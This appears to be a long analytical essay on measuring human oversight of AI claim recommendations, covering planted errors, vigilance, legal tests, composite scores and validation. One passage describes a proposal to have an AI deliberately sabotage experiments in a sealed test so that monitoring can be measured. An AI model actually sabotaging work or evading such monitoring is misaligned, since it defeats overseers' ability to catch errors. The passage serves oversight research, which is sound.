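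Suppose the insurer plants 20 errors among the 1,000 claims a reviewer handles each week. It would have 100 planted errors after five weeks, but would need almost 18 weeks to reach 357. It could plant errors more often, but that might change how the reviewer works.

The number of projected threats the airport needed roughly doubled over the four years because screeners got better at finding them. Once nearly everyone finds more than 90%, there is little difference between screeners left to measure. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches that level. They couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or were recognising images they had seen before.

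### Seeds that differ from real errors

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images containing projected threats. The screeners judged about a third to be unrealistic because the threat was at an odd angle, seemed to pass through another object, or lay somewhere a terrorist would not have put it. Most of the problems came from images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray. Of those images, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of images where the threat was inside a bag.

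Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners probably find a larger share of projected threats than they would of real ones. They still think the detection rate for projected threats is useful for comparing screeners, because screeners who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test.

Reviewers might recognize a planted claim by an old policy number or a reason that doesn't sound like the system's. The insurer could test for this by telling some assessors that a batch contains planted claims and asking them to pick those out. If the assessors do no better than chance, the reviewers probably can't spot the planted claims either.

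Even a perfectly disguised seed may be easier to catch than a real error, because the insurer can plant only the types of mistake somebody has already discovered. A forgery that the system, the reviewers and the auditors have all missed will never be among the seeds. Dropping claims on which the senior assessors disagree removes more of the hard cases. The catch rate on seeds therefore probably overstates how often reviewers catch the system's own errors.

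### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks are rarer still, at well below 1%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

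Reviewers may catch fewer errors without becoming less able to recognize them. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find fewer of them, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that nothing is there. In signal detection terms, they become more reluctant to raise an alarm.

Planting errors can change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Suppose the system improves until it is wrong on only 1% of claims, and the insurer plants wrong recommendations in another 5%. The reviewer now meets an error in about one claim in 17 instead of one in 100, and will probably be more alert. The insurer can't assume she would catch the same share of errors if the planting stopped.

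The extra vigilance may be worth having in itself. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Of the 250 ordinary displays, 10% contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and told students afterwards where it was, they found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

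But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted displays contained that kind. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew people's attention to similar-looking shapes without making them inspect more of the display. Chen and Howe describe an older experiment in which showing a water bottle on 44% of images didn't help people find a gun that appeared on 1%. An insurer that planted only forged invoices might make its reviewers better at spotting forgeries without helping them notice lapsed policies.

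Heavy seeding can also increase false overrides. In Chen and Howe's experiments, the real target appeared on 4% of images, and planted targets raised the share of images with a target to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the experiments gave no convincing evidence that their sensitivity had improved. Two people viewed each image in the comparison group, so this wasn't a clean test of planting. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that false alarms also rose with a successful remedy by Wolfe and colleagues, which inserted short bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

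False alarms would do the insurer a lot of harm because the system is usually right. With 900 correct recommendations and 100 wrong ones, raising the catch rate by one percentage point corrects one more claim, while raising the false override rate by one point causes nine more errors. Before choosing a seeding rate, the insurer could use a low rate in some weeks and a higher one in others, then audit a sample of ordinary claims from each to see how the catch and false override rates changed.

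### What a catch shows

When a reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation and gives the right reason, she shows that she was paying attention and knew enough to recognise the problem. This is also fair evidence that the recommendation didn't determine her decision on that claim. We can only infer that she is independent on other claims, because she might catch glaring errors but defer to the system whenever she is in doubt, or she might paste every file into a second AI system and follow its answer.

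A high score doesn't rule out copying either. A reviewer who would judge 95% of claims correctly on her own, but copies the system on a random 16% of claims, would catch 80% of its errors and wrongly override about 4% of its correct recommendations. Her results would nearly match those of the reviewer with a d′ of 2.49, the best in the table. Unless the insurer knew how accurate she was on her own, it would have no reason to suspect that she copied the system on one claim in six.

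A miss doesn't prove that she deferred, either, because she might have made the same mistake unaided.

### Comparing the AI's own errors with planted ones

Mohamed Chahine Ghanem, a computer scientist at Keele University, proposed a measure of independence based on two miss rates in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, published in July 2026. He calls it the coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

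If a reviewer misses 50% of the system's own errors and 20% of the planted ones, her ratio is 2.5. Ghanem treats a ratio of 1 as a sign of independence. A higher ratio means the reviewer and the system tend to fail on the same cases, and a lower one means they do so less often than expected by chance.

The idea comes from research on software reliability. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that versions of a program written by separate teams fail together more often than engineers had hoped, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

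The same thing can happen with claims. Suppose half the claims are easy and half are hard. The system is wrong on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and a reviewer who never sees its recommendations would miss 5% of errors on easy claims and 35% on hard ones. Nine-tenths of the system's errors are on hard claims, so she would miss 32% of its errors overall. If the insurer splits its planted errors evenly between easy and hard claims, she would miss 20% of those. The ratio of the two miss rates is 1.6, even though the system has not influenced her.

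The insurer can separate difficulty from influence by giving the same claims to comparable reviewers who see no recommendation. The reviewer in the earlier example misses 50% of the system's own errors and 20% of the planted ones. If unaided reviewers reach the same wrong answers at the same rates, the claims the system gets wrong are simply harder. If unaided reviewers are wrong on only 20% of each group, seeing the system's recommendations probably caused the additional misses, perhaps because the system gives more persuasive reasons for its own mistakes than the insurer wrote for the planted ones.

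These comparisons need a lot of data. If reviewers miss 10 of 20 real errors and four of 20 planted ones, the ratio of the miss rates is 2.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 6.7. With 200 of each at the same miss rates, the interval would be about 1.8 to 3.4. To find 200 real errors at a 10% error rate, the insurer would have to audit about 2,000 claims, including those where the reviewer accepted the recommendation. Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of fault and measuring it again whenever the model changes. He also advises keeping the planted cases secret and replacing them regularly.

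Ghanem's paper reports no new experiment. One of its untested hypotheses is that a reviewer's ratio will be higher if she sees the machine's verdict before recording her own judgment than if she sees it afterwards. He cites indirect support, including the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues.

I doubt the ratio is the right outcome for testing this on claims, where the planted errors also look like the system's recommendations. A reviewer who copies them will miss more errors of both kinds, which can lower the ratio. The table starts from reviewers who would miss 50% and 20% unaided.

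| | Misses, AI's own errors | Misses, planted errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no recommendation | 50% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Copies on half the claims | 75% | 60% | 1.25 |
| Copies on every claim | 100% | 100% | 1 |

By Ghanem's reading, the reviewer who copies every AI verdict would count as independent. In an experiment, showing the verdict first could therefore lower the ratio even while making reviewers defer more. Researchers who test the hypothesis should instead compare miss rates on the same claims between reviewers who judge before seeing the verdict and those who judge after.

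## Which dimensions should a score contain, and should they be added up?

Suppose an insurer has measured how long its reviewers take, what they open, how much the recommendation influences them and how many errors they catch. It will have a dozen figures for each person, and its managers will probably want a single score. Before they combine the figures, they have to decide which ones to include and whether the total would mean anything. Legal tests of human involvement and researchers' proposals for measuring oversight both include lists of dimensions to start from.

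### Legal tests of human involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company can avoid this rule, Article 22, by having a person make the decision, which gives it a reason to hire people who just click "accept". In 2017 the EU's data protection regulators published guidelines to prevent this. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that rubber-stamping doesn't count under the guidelines, and that oversight must come from "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision". Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that review must be more than a token gesture and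 thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person supplied.

An auditor can check a reviewer's authority and competence from her job description, training record and software permissions. It is harder to establish whether she assessed all the relevant data, because that can vary from claim to claim. Meeting this requirement also takes more reading than the cheapest policy in the earlier example, which left 800 of the 1,000 claims unread. Under the guidelines, those 800 would look like automated decisions.

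On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but it failed to show that this was much more than a symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after an initial warning and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It overturned a lower court's finding on human review, so the decisions counted as solely automated, according to Fountain Court Chambers. The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain algorithmic decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

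Uber lacked evidence about how its staff reviewed decisions. An override rate wouldn't have provided it, because staff can reverse a decision without hearing from the driver or learning anything new.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that overseers of high-risk systems be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, override or disregard them, and intervene. A provider can satisfy much of this through system design, but showing that overseers could override the system doesn't show that they ever examined a case. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks offer little guidance on whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

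Article 14 does set one number, for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

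The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. This test sensibly combines the agreement rate with evidence of checking, since either can mislead on its own. The guidance doesn't set a percentage for "routinely".

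California's privacy regulator counts a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Arizona's HB 2175, a 2025 law on health insurance, comes closest to requiring independence. Before an insurer refuses a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The ban on relying "solely" on a recommendation is weak, because a director who briefly considered one other fact could argue that she had complied. Like the WISeR pilot, the law covers only refusals, not mistaken payments.

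Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, none of these tests sets a numerical requirement, so an insurer has no minimum time per claim, maximum agreement rate or minimum catch rate to follow. The tests also don't require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

### What researchers would measure

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists seven conditions for effective human review and a way to check each:

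- Competence: how many planted errors she catches without help.
- Time: the median review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue.
- Information: an audit of decision records for missing fields.
- Judgment before verdict: the share of decisions with a recorded first judgment, and how often she disagrees with the machine.
- Vigilance: her catch rate over time, and her override rate compared with the machine's error rate.
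- Organisational independence: reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest.
- Authority to halt the system: how long a halt takes in drills.

Ghanem doesn't set a pass mark for any of these, but he argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That test is too strict, because the careful claims reviewer who read every file and had good reason to accept all 1,000 recommendations would fail it.

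Mitchell and colleagues would look for warning signs in how a person's reviewing changes, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise as the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers might also disagree less often, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. An insurer would need to rule out innocent causes, such as growing expertise or a better system. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. An insurer that turned these signs into a score for each reviewer would be using the data to evaluate performance too.

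Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a dependency ratio:

D = accuracy of the AI alone / accuracy of the person and AI together

Di Santi and Florida's human reliance index is 1 − D. In an invented example, a person working alone diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, an AI 80%, and the two together 92%. Together they do 15% better than the AI alone, but D is 0.87. Di Santi and Florida label ratios from 0.8 to 1 "AI-dominated" and those between 0.5 and 0.8 "balanced collaboration".

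They describe these cutoffs as heuristic, and the cutoffs don't work for an accurate system. If the AI is right on 90% of claims, a reviewer who is right on every claim still gets a ratio of 0.9. Reaching the balanced band would require her to be right on more than 112% of claims, which is impossible. The human reliance index also doesn't measure reliance. In the insurance example, the reviewer who never sees a recommendation would score about −0.13, lower than the copyist's 0, because she is less accurate.

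Di Santi and Florida tested their measures on a computer simulation with no human data. In the basic version, a simulated worker who used the AI produced work about as good as the AI's, so combining their abilities could not improve the result. The pair did no better than the stronger of the two alone in all 2,640 combinations of settings. When they added a term that rewarded combining human and AI ability, the pair did better than the stronger one alone in 556 of 1,215 runs. The simulation served its purpose of showing that the measures can distinguish patterns built into it, but it can't justify a cutoff for real reviewers.

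A more useful part of their scheme is a periodic test with the AI switched off, to see whether people's own skill is declining. If an insurer ran the test on randomly chosen claims from the ordinary queue, it could also measure the AI's influence on reviewers, as in the Dane County trial.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the use of AI in AI research. It distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight from the oversight it achieves. To measure capacity, a company could instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed test environment and count how often the company's monitoring catches the sabotage. To measure the oversight it achieves, the company could track how much time researchers spend reviewing AI outputs, ask staff what oversight they exercised over the AI's role in major decisions, and record how many AI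 outputs prove defective after different levels of review. It could also list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval, which would show where nobody is reviewing.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that time spent reviewing doesn't capture mental effort, that "review" may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another, and that defects count only if someone finds them. Comparing levels of review could also mislead if a company sends its riskiest outputs for the closest review, because those outputs might still have the most defects afterwards, even if the review caught many. An insurer could avoid this by choosing at random which claims get a closer review.

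Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because some can make up for the weaknesses of others, but they don't add up the metrics.

### Four kinds of measure

The candidate dimensions fall into four groups: process, influence, result and conditions. The first three correspond to the questions used throughout the insurance example, which are whether the reviewer did any checking, whether the recommendation changed her decision, and whether the final decision was better. Conditions determine whether she had a fair chance to review the claim.

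| Kind of measure | From the legal tests | From the research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Authority, competence, access to relevant data | Enough time, organisational independence, power to halt the system |
| Process | Assessing all relevant data, reviewing each case individually | Review times, requests for evidence, recorded first judgments |
| Influence | Not relying solely on a recommendation | Rate of disagreement |
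| Result | None | Catch rate, defects that remain after review |

The four research proposals are weakest at measuring the AI's influence on the reviewer. They use little besides the rate of disagreement, and none includes randomly hiding or varying the AI's recommendations, which would measure influence more directly.

Measures of a reviewer's working conditions mostly describe her employer. An insurer, for example, decides how many claims she gets, what her screen shows and whether her manager punishes her for overriding the AI. If the insurer included these conditions in her personal score, she would lose points for a caseload she didn't choose.

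### One trait or several ingredients?

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's temperature in the mouth, ear and armpit. A fever raises all three readings, and each has some random error. Measurement researchers call these reflective indicators because they all reflect one underlying quantity. Averaging them makes sense because the errors partly cancel. The average of four equally noisy readings with unrelated errors has half the random error of a single reading.

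A cost-of-living index, by contrast, consists of rents, food prices and train fares, rather than measuring a hidden cost of living that makes them rise. Researchers call such components formative indicators. Rents can rise while fares fall without either figure being wrong. Leaving out rent would change what the index measures, whereas leaving out a thermometer reading only makes the estimate of a fever a little noisier. The weights also matter much more, because they determine how far cheaper fares make up for higher rent. Choosing the weights requires deciding what the index is for, because statisticians can't find the right ones just by studying how the prices move together.

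Some measures of review may be reflective. If reviewers who catch many forged invoices also catch many misread dates and outdated policies, the insurer could reasonably average the three catch rates to measure a general ability to spot bad recommendations. It should first check that the rates do rise together, because in the search experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit of planted targets depended on the kind of target.

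Time, authority and information are formative dimensions. Giving a reviewer more time doesn't give her more authority, and she needs both. The Polish job-centre clerks could formally refuse the algorithm's results, but they lacked time and feared their supervisors. An average score for their conditions might have looked acceptable because their formal authority would have raised it.

Conditions, process and results are closer to a causal chain than to signs of one trait called "good review", because time allows checking and checking allows a reviewer to catch errors. Adding all three counts much of the same thing repeatedly when each step leads to the next. If a step fails, the total doesn't show which one. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, checking often failed to catch errors. The programmers nearly always did some extra checking but left most of the hidden defects in place.

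Correlations between the measures don't show whether they reflect one trait. An office with enough staff may also have managers who tolerate overrides, so time and authority could be correlated across offices for reasons unrelated to the reviewers themselves. Training reviewers to spot bad recommendations would be a more informative test. If their catch rates then rose on every type of error, including types the training didn't cover, the insurer would have some reason to believe in a general ability.

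The AI's influence on the reviewer is the hardest dimension to include in a total. Other things equal, a reviewer should have enough time, check the evidence and catch errors, but less influence isn't always better. If the insurer gave points for low influence, the reviewer who tosses a coin would get full marks on that dimension.

### Three reviewers

Three reviewers each handle 1,000 claims, and the AI is wrong on 100 of each reviewer's claims.

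| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 20% | 40% | 85% |
| False override rate | 1% | 12% | 1% |
| AI errors corrected | 20 | 40 | 85 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 9 | 108 | 9 |
| Override rate | 3% | 15% | 9% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 69% | 27% | 90% |
| Correct final decisions | 91.1% | 83.2% | 97.6% |

If the insurer took overrides as a sign of independent judgment, it would rank B first, even though B gets fewer decisions right than the 90% that accepting every recommendation would. C corrects more than twice as many errors as B with far fewer overrides.

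Comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate, as Ghanem suggests, works better here. C overrides 9% of recommendations and the AI is wrong on 10%, while A's override rate is well below the AI's error rate and B's is well above it. However, a reviewer could match the error rate exactly by rejecting every tenth recommendation unread, just as they could meet an override quota.

Di Santi and Florida's human reliance index ranks the three reviewers correctly, with C at 0.08, A at 0.01 and B at −0.08, but only because the index rises with accuracy when the AI stays the same. C's dependency ratio is 0.92, so her work would count as AI-dominated under their cutoffs even though she catches most of the AI's errors.

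C is better than B on both the catch rate and the false override rate. She has the same false override rate as A and a much higher catch rate. The insurer can therefore rank her first without deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. It does have to decide this to rank A against B, because B catches 20 more errors but also overturns 99 more correct recommendations. B is better than A only if letting an AI error through does more than about five times as much harm as overturning a correct recommendation.

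### A weighted sum

Suppose the insurer also records how often each reviewer had enough time for a claim and what share of the necessary documents she opened. It averages these with two measures of results, the catch rate and the share of correct recommendations she left unchanged.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with enough time | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| Necessary documents opened | 90% | 95% | 55% |
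| Catch rate | 20% | 40% | 85% |
| Correct recommendations left alone | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| Average | 76% | 78% | 75% |

The average ranks the best reviewer, C, last and the reviewer who does more harm than good first. C might be an experienced assessor with the heaviest caseload, who knows which page is likely to reveal a problem. Her caseload and the smaller number of documents she opens lower her average, although her results show that she managed well without opening more.

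C would overtake B if the catch rate were weighted slightly more than 1.3 times as heavily as each of the other measures. Nothing in the table shows whether that weight is too high or too low. An insurer could choose the weights after seeing which reviewers they favour, perhaps without realising it.

Equal weights also imply a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. One percentage point on the catch rate represents one of the AI's 100 errors, while one point on correct recommendations left alone represents nine claims. By counting these points equally, the insurer treats a missed error as nine times as bad as a false override, which it probably didn't intend. If the AI were wrong on only 1% of claims, the same weights would treat a missed error as 99 times as bad.

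### Minimum thresholds

With thresholds, a reviewer or a workplace has to reach a minimum on each measure, and a high score on one can't compensate for failing another. The legal tests mostly work this way. A reviewer who studies every document but can't change the decision fails the European test. Spanish police officers can raise a woman's computed risk level but can't lower it, so even with more time they could correct the system only when it underestimates the risk.

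*Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly wouldn't count an operator as oversight at all if she lacks the necessary competence, information or time. If decisions have to happen faster than a competent person can review them, Ghanem would stop asking for approval of each one and instead have someone set limits in advance on what the machine may do, allow only actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough, and audit a sample afterwards. A failed threshold for time can show that the review step can't work as designed, whereas a low time score within an average would only look like something to improve.

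Thresholds suit conditions because a good review can be impossible when a condition isn't met. They are less suitable for process. If the insurer required reviewers to open 80% of the necessary documents, A and B would pass and C would fail. The insurer might still have to enforce this threshold if the law required an assessment of all the relevant data, but it shouldn't treat C's failure as evidence that she catches fewer errors.

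Chance also affects who passes. Suppose reviewers must catch at least half of 100 planted errors. A reviewer who catches 55% of errors on average would fail about 13% of the time. If she were equally close to the threshold on five unrelated measures, she would fail at least one about half the time. An insurer that uses several thresholds should therefore investigate a narrow failure before acting on it.

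### A profile, with one sum inside it

A profile, which reports the measures separately, is less convenient than one number but gives the insurer a better idea of what to do. Reviewer A rarely overrides the AI and is usually right when she does. Giving her some claims without recommendations would help show whether she lacks skill or defers too much. Reviewer B opens nearly all the documents, so telling her to check more would probably achieve little. The insurer should look at her false overrides to see whether she misunderstands the policies or distrusts the system. Reviewer C's results are good, but she needs a smaller caseload if the insurer wants her to have enough time for every claim.

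People who read a profile may still combine the figures in their heads. Two managers may weigh them differently, but they can at least see what they disagree about.

The most defensible arrangement is to apply thresholds to the conditions, which the employer has to meet, and to report process and influence separately for each reviewer. Results can be added up, because the insurer can express missed errors and false overrides in the same unit. If a missed error costs $150 and a false override costs $50, the cost of wrong decisions per 1,000 claims is

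$150 × missed errors + $50 × false overrides

This comes to $12,450 for A, $14,400 for B and $2,700 for C, compared with $15,000 if nobody reviewed the claims. At these prices B does slightly more good than harm, because a missed error costs three times as much as a false override. Before counting the reviewers' wages, B's review saves the insurer $600 and C's saves $12,300.

These weights are also a judgment, and a claimant might object to the prices, but the insurer can state them openly and recalculate if they change. It has no comparable price for an opened document or an extra minute of reading, because the value of either depends on whether it helps the reviewer make a better decision.

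## How can a score be validated, and what happens once reviewers know they are scored?

The recommendation's influence is the part of a reviewer's profile that takes the most work to measure, because the insurer has to hide or vary what she sees. Estimating that influence from data the software already collects would be easier. Suppose the insurer combines her override rate, her response times and the share of necessary documents she opens into one number called an independence score. A high score should mean that recommendations have little effect on her decisions, but this depends on the score's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is named after.

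### What makes a measure valid?

Sometimes a test only has to predict an outcome. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange wooden blocks, as long as those who do it well turn out to be good workers. But tests of anxiety or intelligence have no single outcome that everyone accepts as the standard to check them against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed validating such a test against a network of predictions about what it is meant to measure. People who score high on a test of proneness to anxiety should sweat more when they hear they have failed an exam, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If scores also rose with career ambition, the test might be measuring a desire for academic success.

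A network for independence might predict that reviewers defer more when they have less time, and that a slower computer doesn't make them defer less. People have to agree on the network before they can agree on what the evidence shows. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility, so one concludes from the same data that a test works and the other that it doesn't. An insurer could have this problem with a reviewer who reads every file and then defers to a more accurate system. A compliance officer looking for evidence of careful reading would expect her to score high, while a statistician interested in causal independence would expect her to score low.

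Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when they use different methods. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call such agreement convergent evidence. They also ask for discriminant evidence that a test does not correlate too highly with tests of other properties. They reanalysed data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected how the children rated each other more than courtesy in particular.

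A test of "social intelligence" failed for lack of evidence that it measured something distinct from other abilities (discriminant evidence). Its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used different kinds of question. Campbell and Fiske found no support in the data for social intelligence as a separate ability.

Response times and records of opened documents have the same weakness as the classmates' ratings, because they come from the same log. A reviewer who works from printed files will seem hasty on both measures. Ibrahim and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they counted cases of overreliance among 1,339 reported AI incidents. Three language models labeled each incident, and the researchers counted it only if all three agreed. The models received identical instructions, so their agreement mostly shows that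 the labels are consistent. It helps that one of the researchers also checked the models' ratings.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. Researchers should therefore study how the property produces a score, not how it correlates with other properties. A reviewer may open few documents because she defers to the system, or because she is an expert who knows which page matters. The insurer would give her the same low score in both cases, but deference would have caused it only in the first.

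This account also suggests that independence may not be a lasting trait. If the same reviewer copies the system's recommendations when she has 1,000 claims a week but judges for herself when she has 500, her score may mainly measure her caseload.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. He describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as an independence score would if it covered only refusals. It may also measure something irrelevant, as a chemistry test does when its questions are hard to read. Similarly, a blind reviewer whose software downloads a whole file at once might appear in the log as having opened one document out of 12.

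Messick counts the consequences of using a score as part of its validity, but he distinguishes harm caused by a faulty measure from harm that follows an accurate one. If the blind reviewer loses her bonus, the measure is at fault. If the score correctly shows that the night shift defers more because it is short-staffed, and the insurer cuts that shift's pay, the measure is accurate but the policy is bad. Evidence that a score is good enough to compare two screen designs therefore doesn't justify using it to discipline anyone.

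### Independence and good review need different yardsticks

The insurer should check an independence score against the measured effect of changing the recommendation, and judge the quality of the review by whether the final decisions are correct. It should not use caught errors for both purposes, even if it plants errors and already has the data, because it might then measure reviewers' skill rather than their independence.

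Suppose every reviewer copies the system on a random 20% of claims, but their accuracy when they judge for themselves ranges from 60% to 95%. They will then catch between 48% and 76% of the system's errors. A written exam on insurance policies would probably predict these catch rates well. An insurer that checked the exam only against catch rates could conclude that it had found an excellent test of independence, even though the reviewers are all equally independent.

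Buser and colleagues, studying airport screeners, and Bahner and colleagues, studying fault diagnosis, compared their measures with what people caught or missed. This comparison is useful for preventing errors, but it doesn't show how much a person's decisions would have changed if the machine had given different advice.

The reverse mistake is to check a measure of good review only against influence, which would make the coin-tosser the ideal reviewer.

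### A validation study

To validate its score, the insurer needs claims whose correct answers it knows. Each claim has three versions, one with the right AI recommendation, one with a wrong recommendation, and one with none. Reviewers would remember a claim they had already seen, so each reviewer sees each claim once, in a version chosen at random. Across many reviewers, every claim appears in all three versions.

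If a third of the claims came with wrong recommendations and a third with right ones, half the visible recommendations would be wrong, and reviewers would soon stop trusting them. To keep the usual error rate of 10%, the insurer could give each reviewer 900 claims with right recommendations, 100 with wrong ones and 100 with none. At 2.4 minutes per claim, the 1,100 claims would take her 44 hours.

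When every claim has a yes-or-no answer, a reviewer's influence estimate is simple:

influence = accuracy with right recommendations − accuracy with wrong ones

This is the average causal effect defined earlier. A reviewer's accuracy without recommendations measures her skill. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who copy the system on randomly chosen claims and judge the rest alone. Each copies a different share of the claims.

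| Reviewer | Accuracy, no recommendation | Accuracy, right recommendation | Accuracy, wrong recommendation | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, often copies | 95% | 97% | 57% | 40 points |
| Average | 80% | 86% | 57% | 29 points |
| Unskilled, seldom copies | 60% | 62% | 57% | 5 points |

All three reviewers catch 57% of the wrong recommendations, but the system influences the skilled reviewer eight times as much as the unskilled one. The skilled reviewer could improve by copying the system's recommendations less, while the unskilled reviewer needs to learn more about insurance.

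With these claim counts, the average reviewer's influence estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is precise enough to tell the skilled reviewer from the unskilled one, but not to rank reviewers who differ by three or four points.

The insurer then checks whether the score predicts the influence estimated in the test. It calculates each reviewer's override rate, response times and document checks from her ordinary work, excluding the test claims. If it used the same decisions for both measures, a reviewer who happened to reject a few extra recommendations would have both a higher override rate and a lower influence estimate, so luck alone would make the score look valid.

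With 120 reviewers, the insurer could use 60 to set the weight of each part of the score. It would then fix the weights and test whether the score predicts the AI's influence on the other 60 better than their skill and the difficulty of their ordinary claims do. The comparison has to include difficulty because disputed claims take longer and lead to more overrides. The insurer can estimate how difficult each type of claim is from the test claims that reviewers judged without a recommendation.

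Suppose skill and difficulty together account for 20% of the differences in influence among the second 60 reviewers. If adding the score raised this to 45%, the log would contain useful information about influence. If the figure rose only to 21%, the score would be little more than an indirect measure of skill. Sixty reviewers would give only a rough estimate, since a correlation of 0.5 between score and influence would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.67.

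Controlling for skill can remove some real independence from the comparison, because a reviewer who knows the policies well may defer less as a result. So the insurer should report the score's correlation with influence both before and after adjusting for skill. Only the adjusted correlation shows whether the score measures something that an exam on insurance policies wouldn't.

Cronbach and Meehl suggest a rough way to express the result as a degree of validity. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, and at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, which they define as unrelated to creativity. Squaring the correlations gives 36% and 16%, so creativity accounts for at least 36% of the differences in scores and at most 84% (100% minus 16%). The lower figure is tentative because the test and the task may share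 something other than creativity. The same calculation would apply to an independence score that correlated at 0.60 with measured influence and 0.40 with skill, but the upper limit would hold only if skill and influence were separate.

### Changing the property on purpose

A correlation still doesn't show that deference produces low scores. Cronbach and Meehl consider retesting people after an experimental intervention more powerful than retesting them after a period in which anything might have happened. They mention Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore a better measure of the ability to plan.

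An insurer could test a score more gently by halving the caseload of randomly chosen reviewers for a month. It could then hide the AI's recommendations on some of their claims to measure how much the AI influences them. If that influence has fallen, their independence scores should have risen. The insurer could also make every document take five seconds longer to load. This would increase response times without making reviewers more independent, so a valid score shouldn't change.

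The insurer should write down in advance which results would make it abandon the score, because it will be easy to find excuses afterwards. These would be good reasons:

- The score predicts influence on the held-out claims no better than skill and difficulty do.
- The score correlates more strongly with unaided accuracy than with influence.
- Reviewers who never see a recommendation get low scores, although the system's influence on them is zero by design.
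- Slower computers change the score, or a lighter caseload reduces influence without changing it.
- The score predicts influence on car claims but not on health claims, and the insurer wants to use it for both.

The last result needn't be fatal if the insurer is willing to use the score only for car claims.

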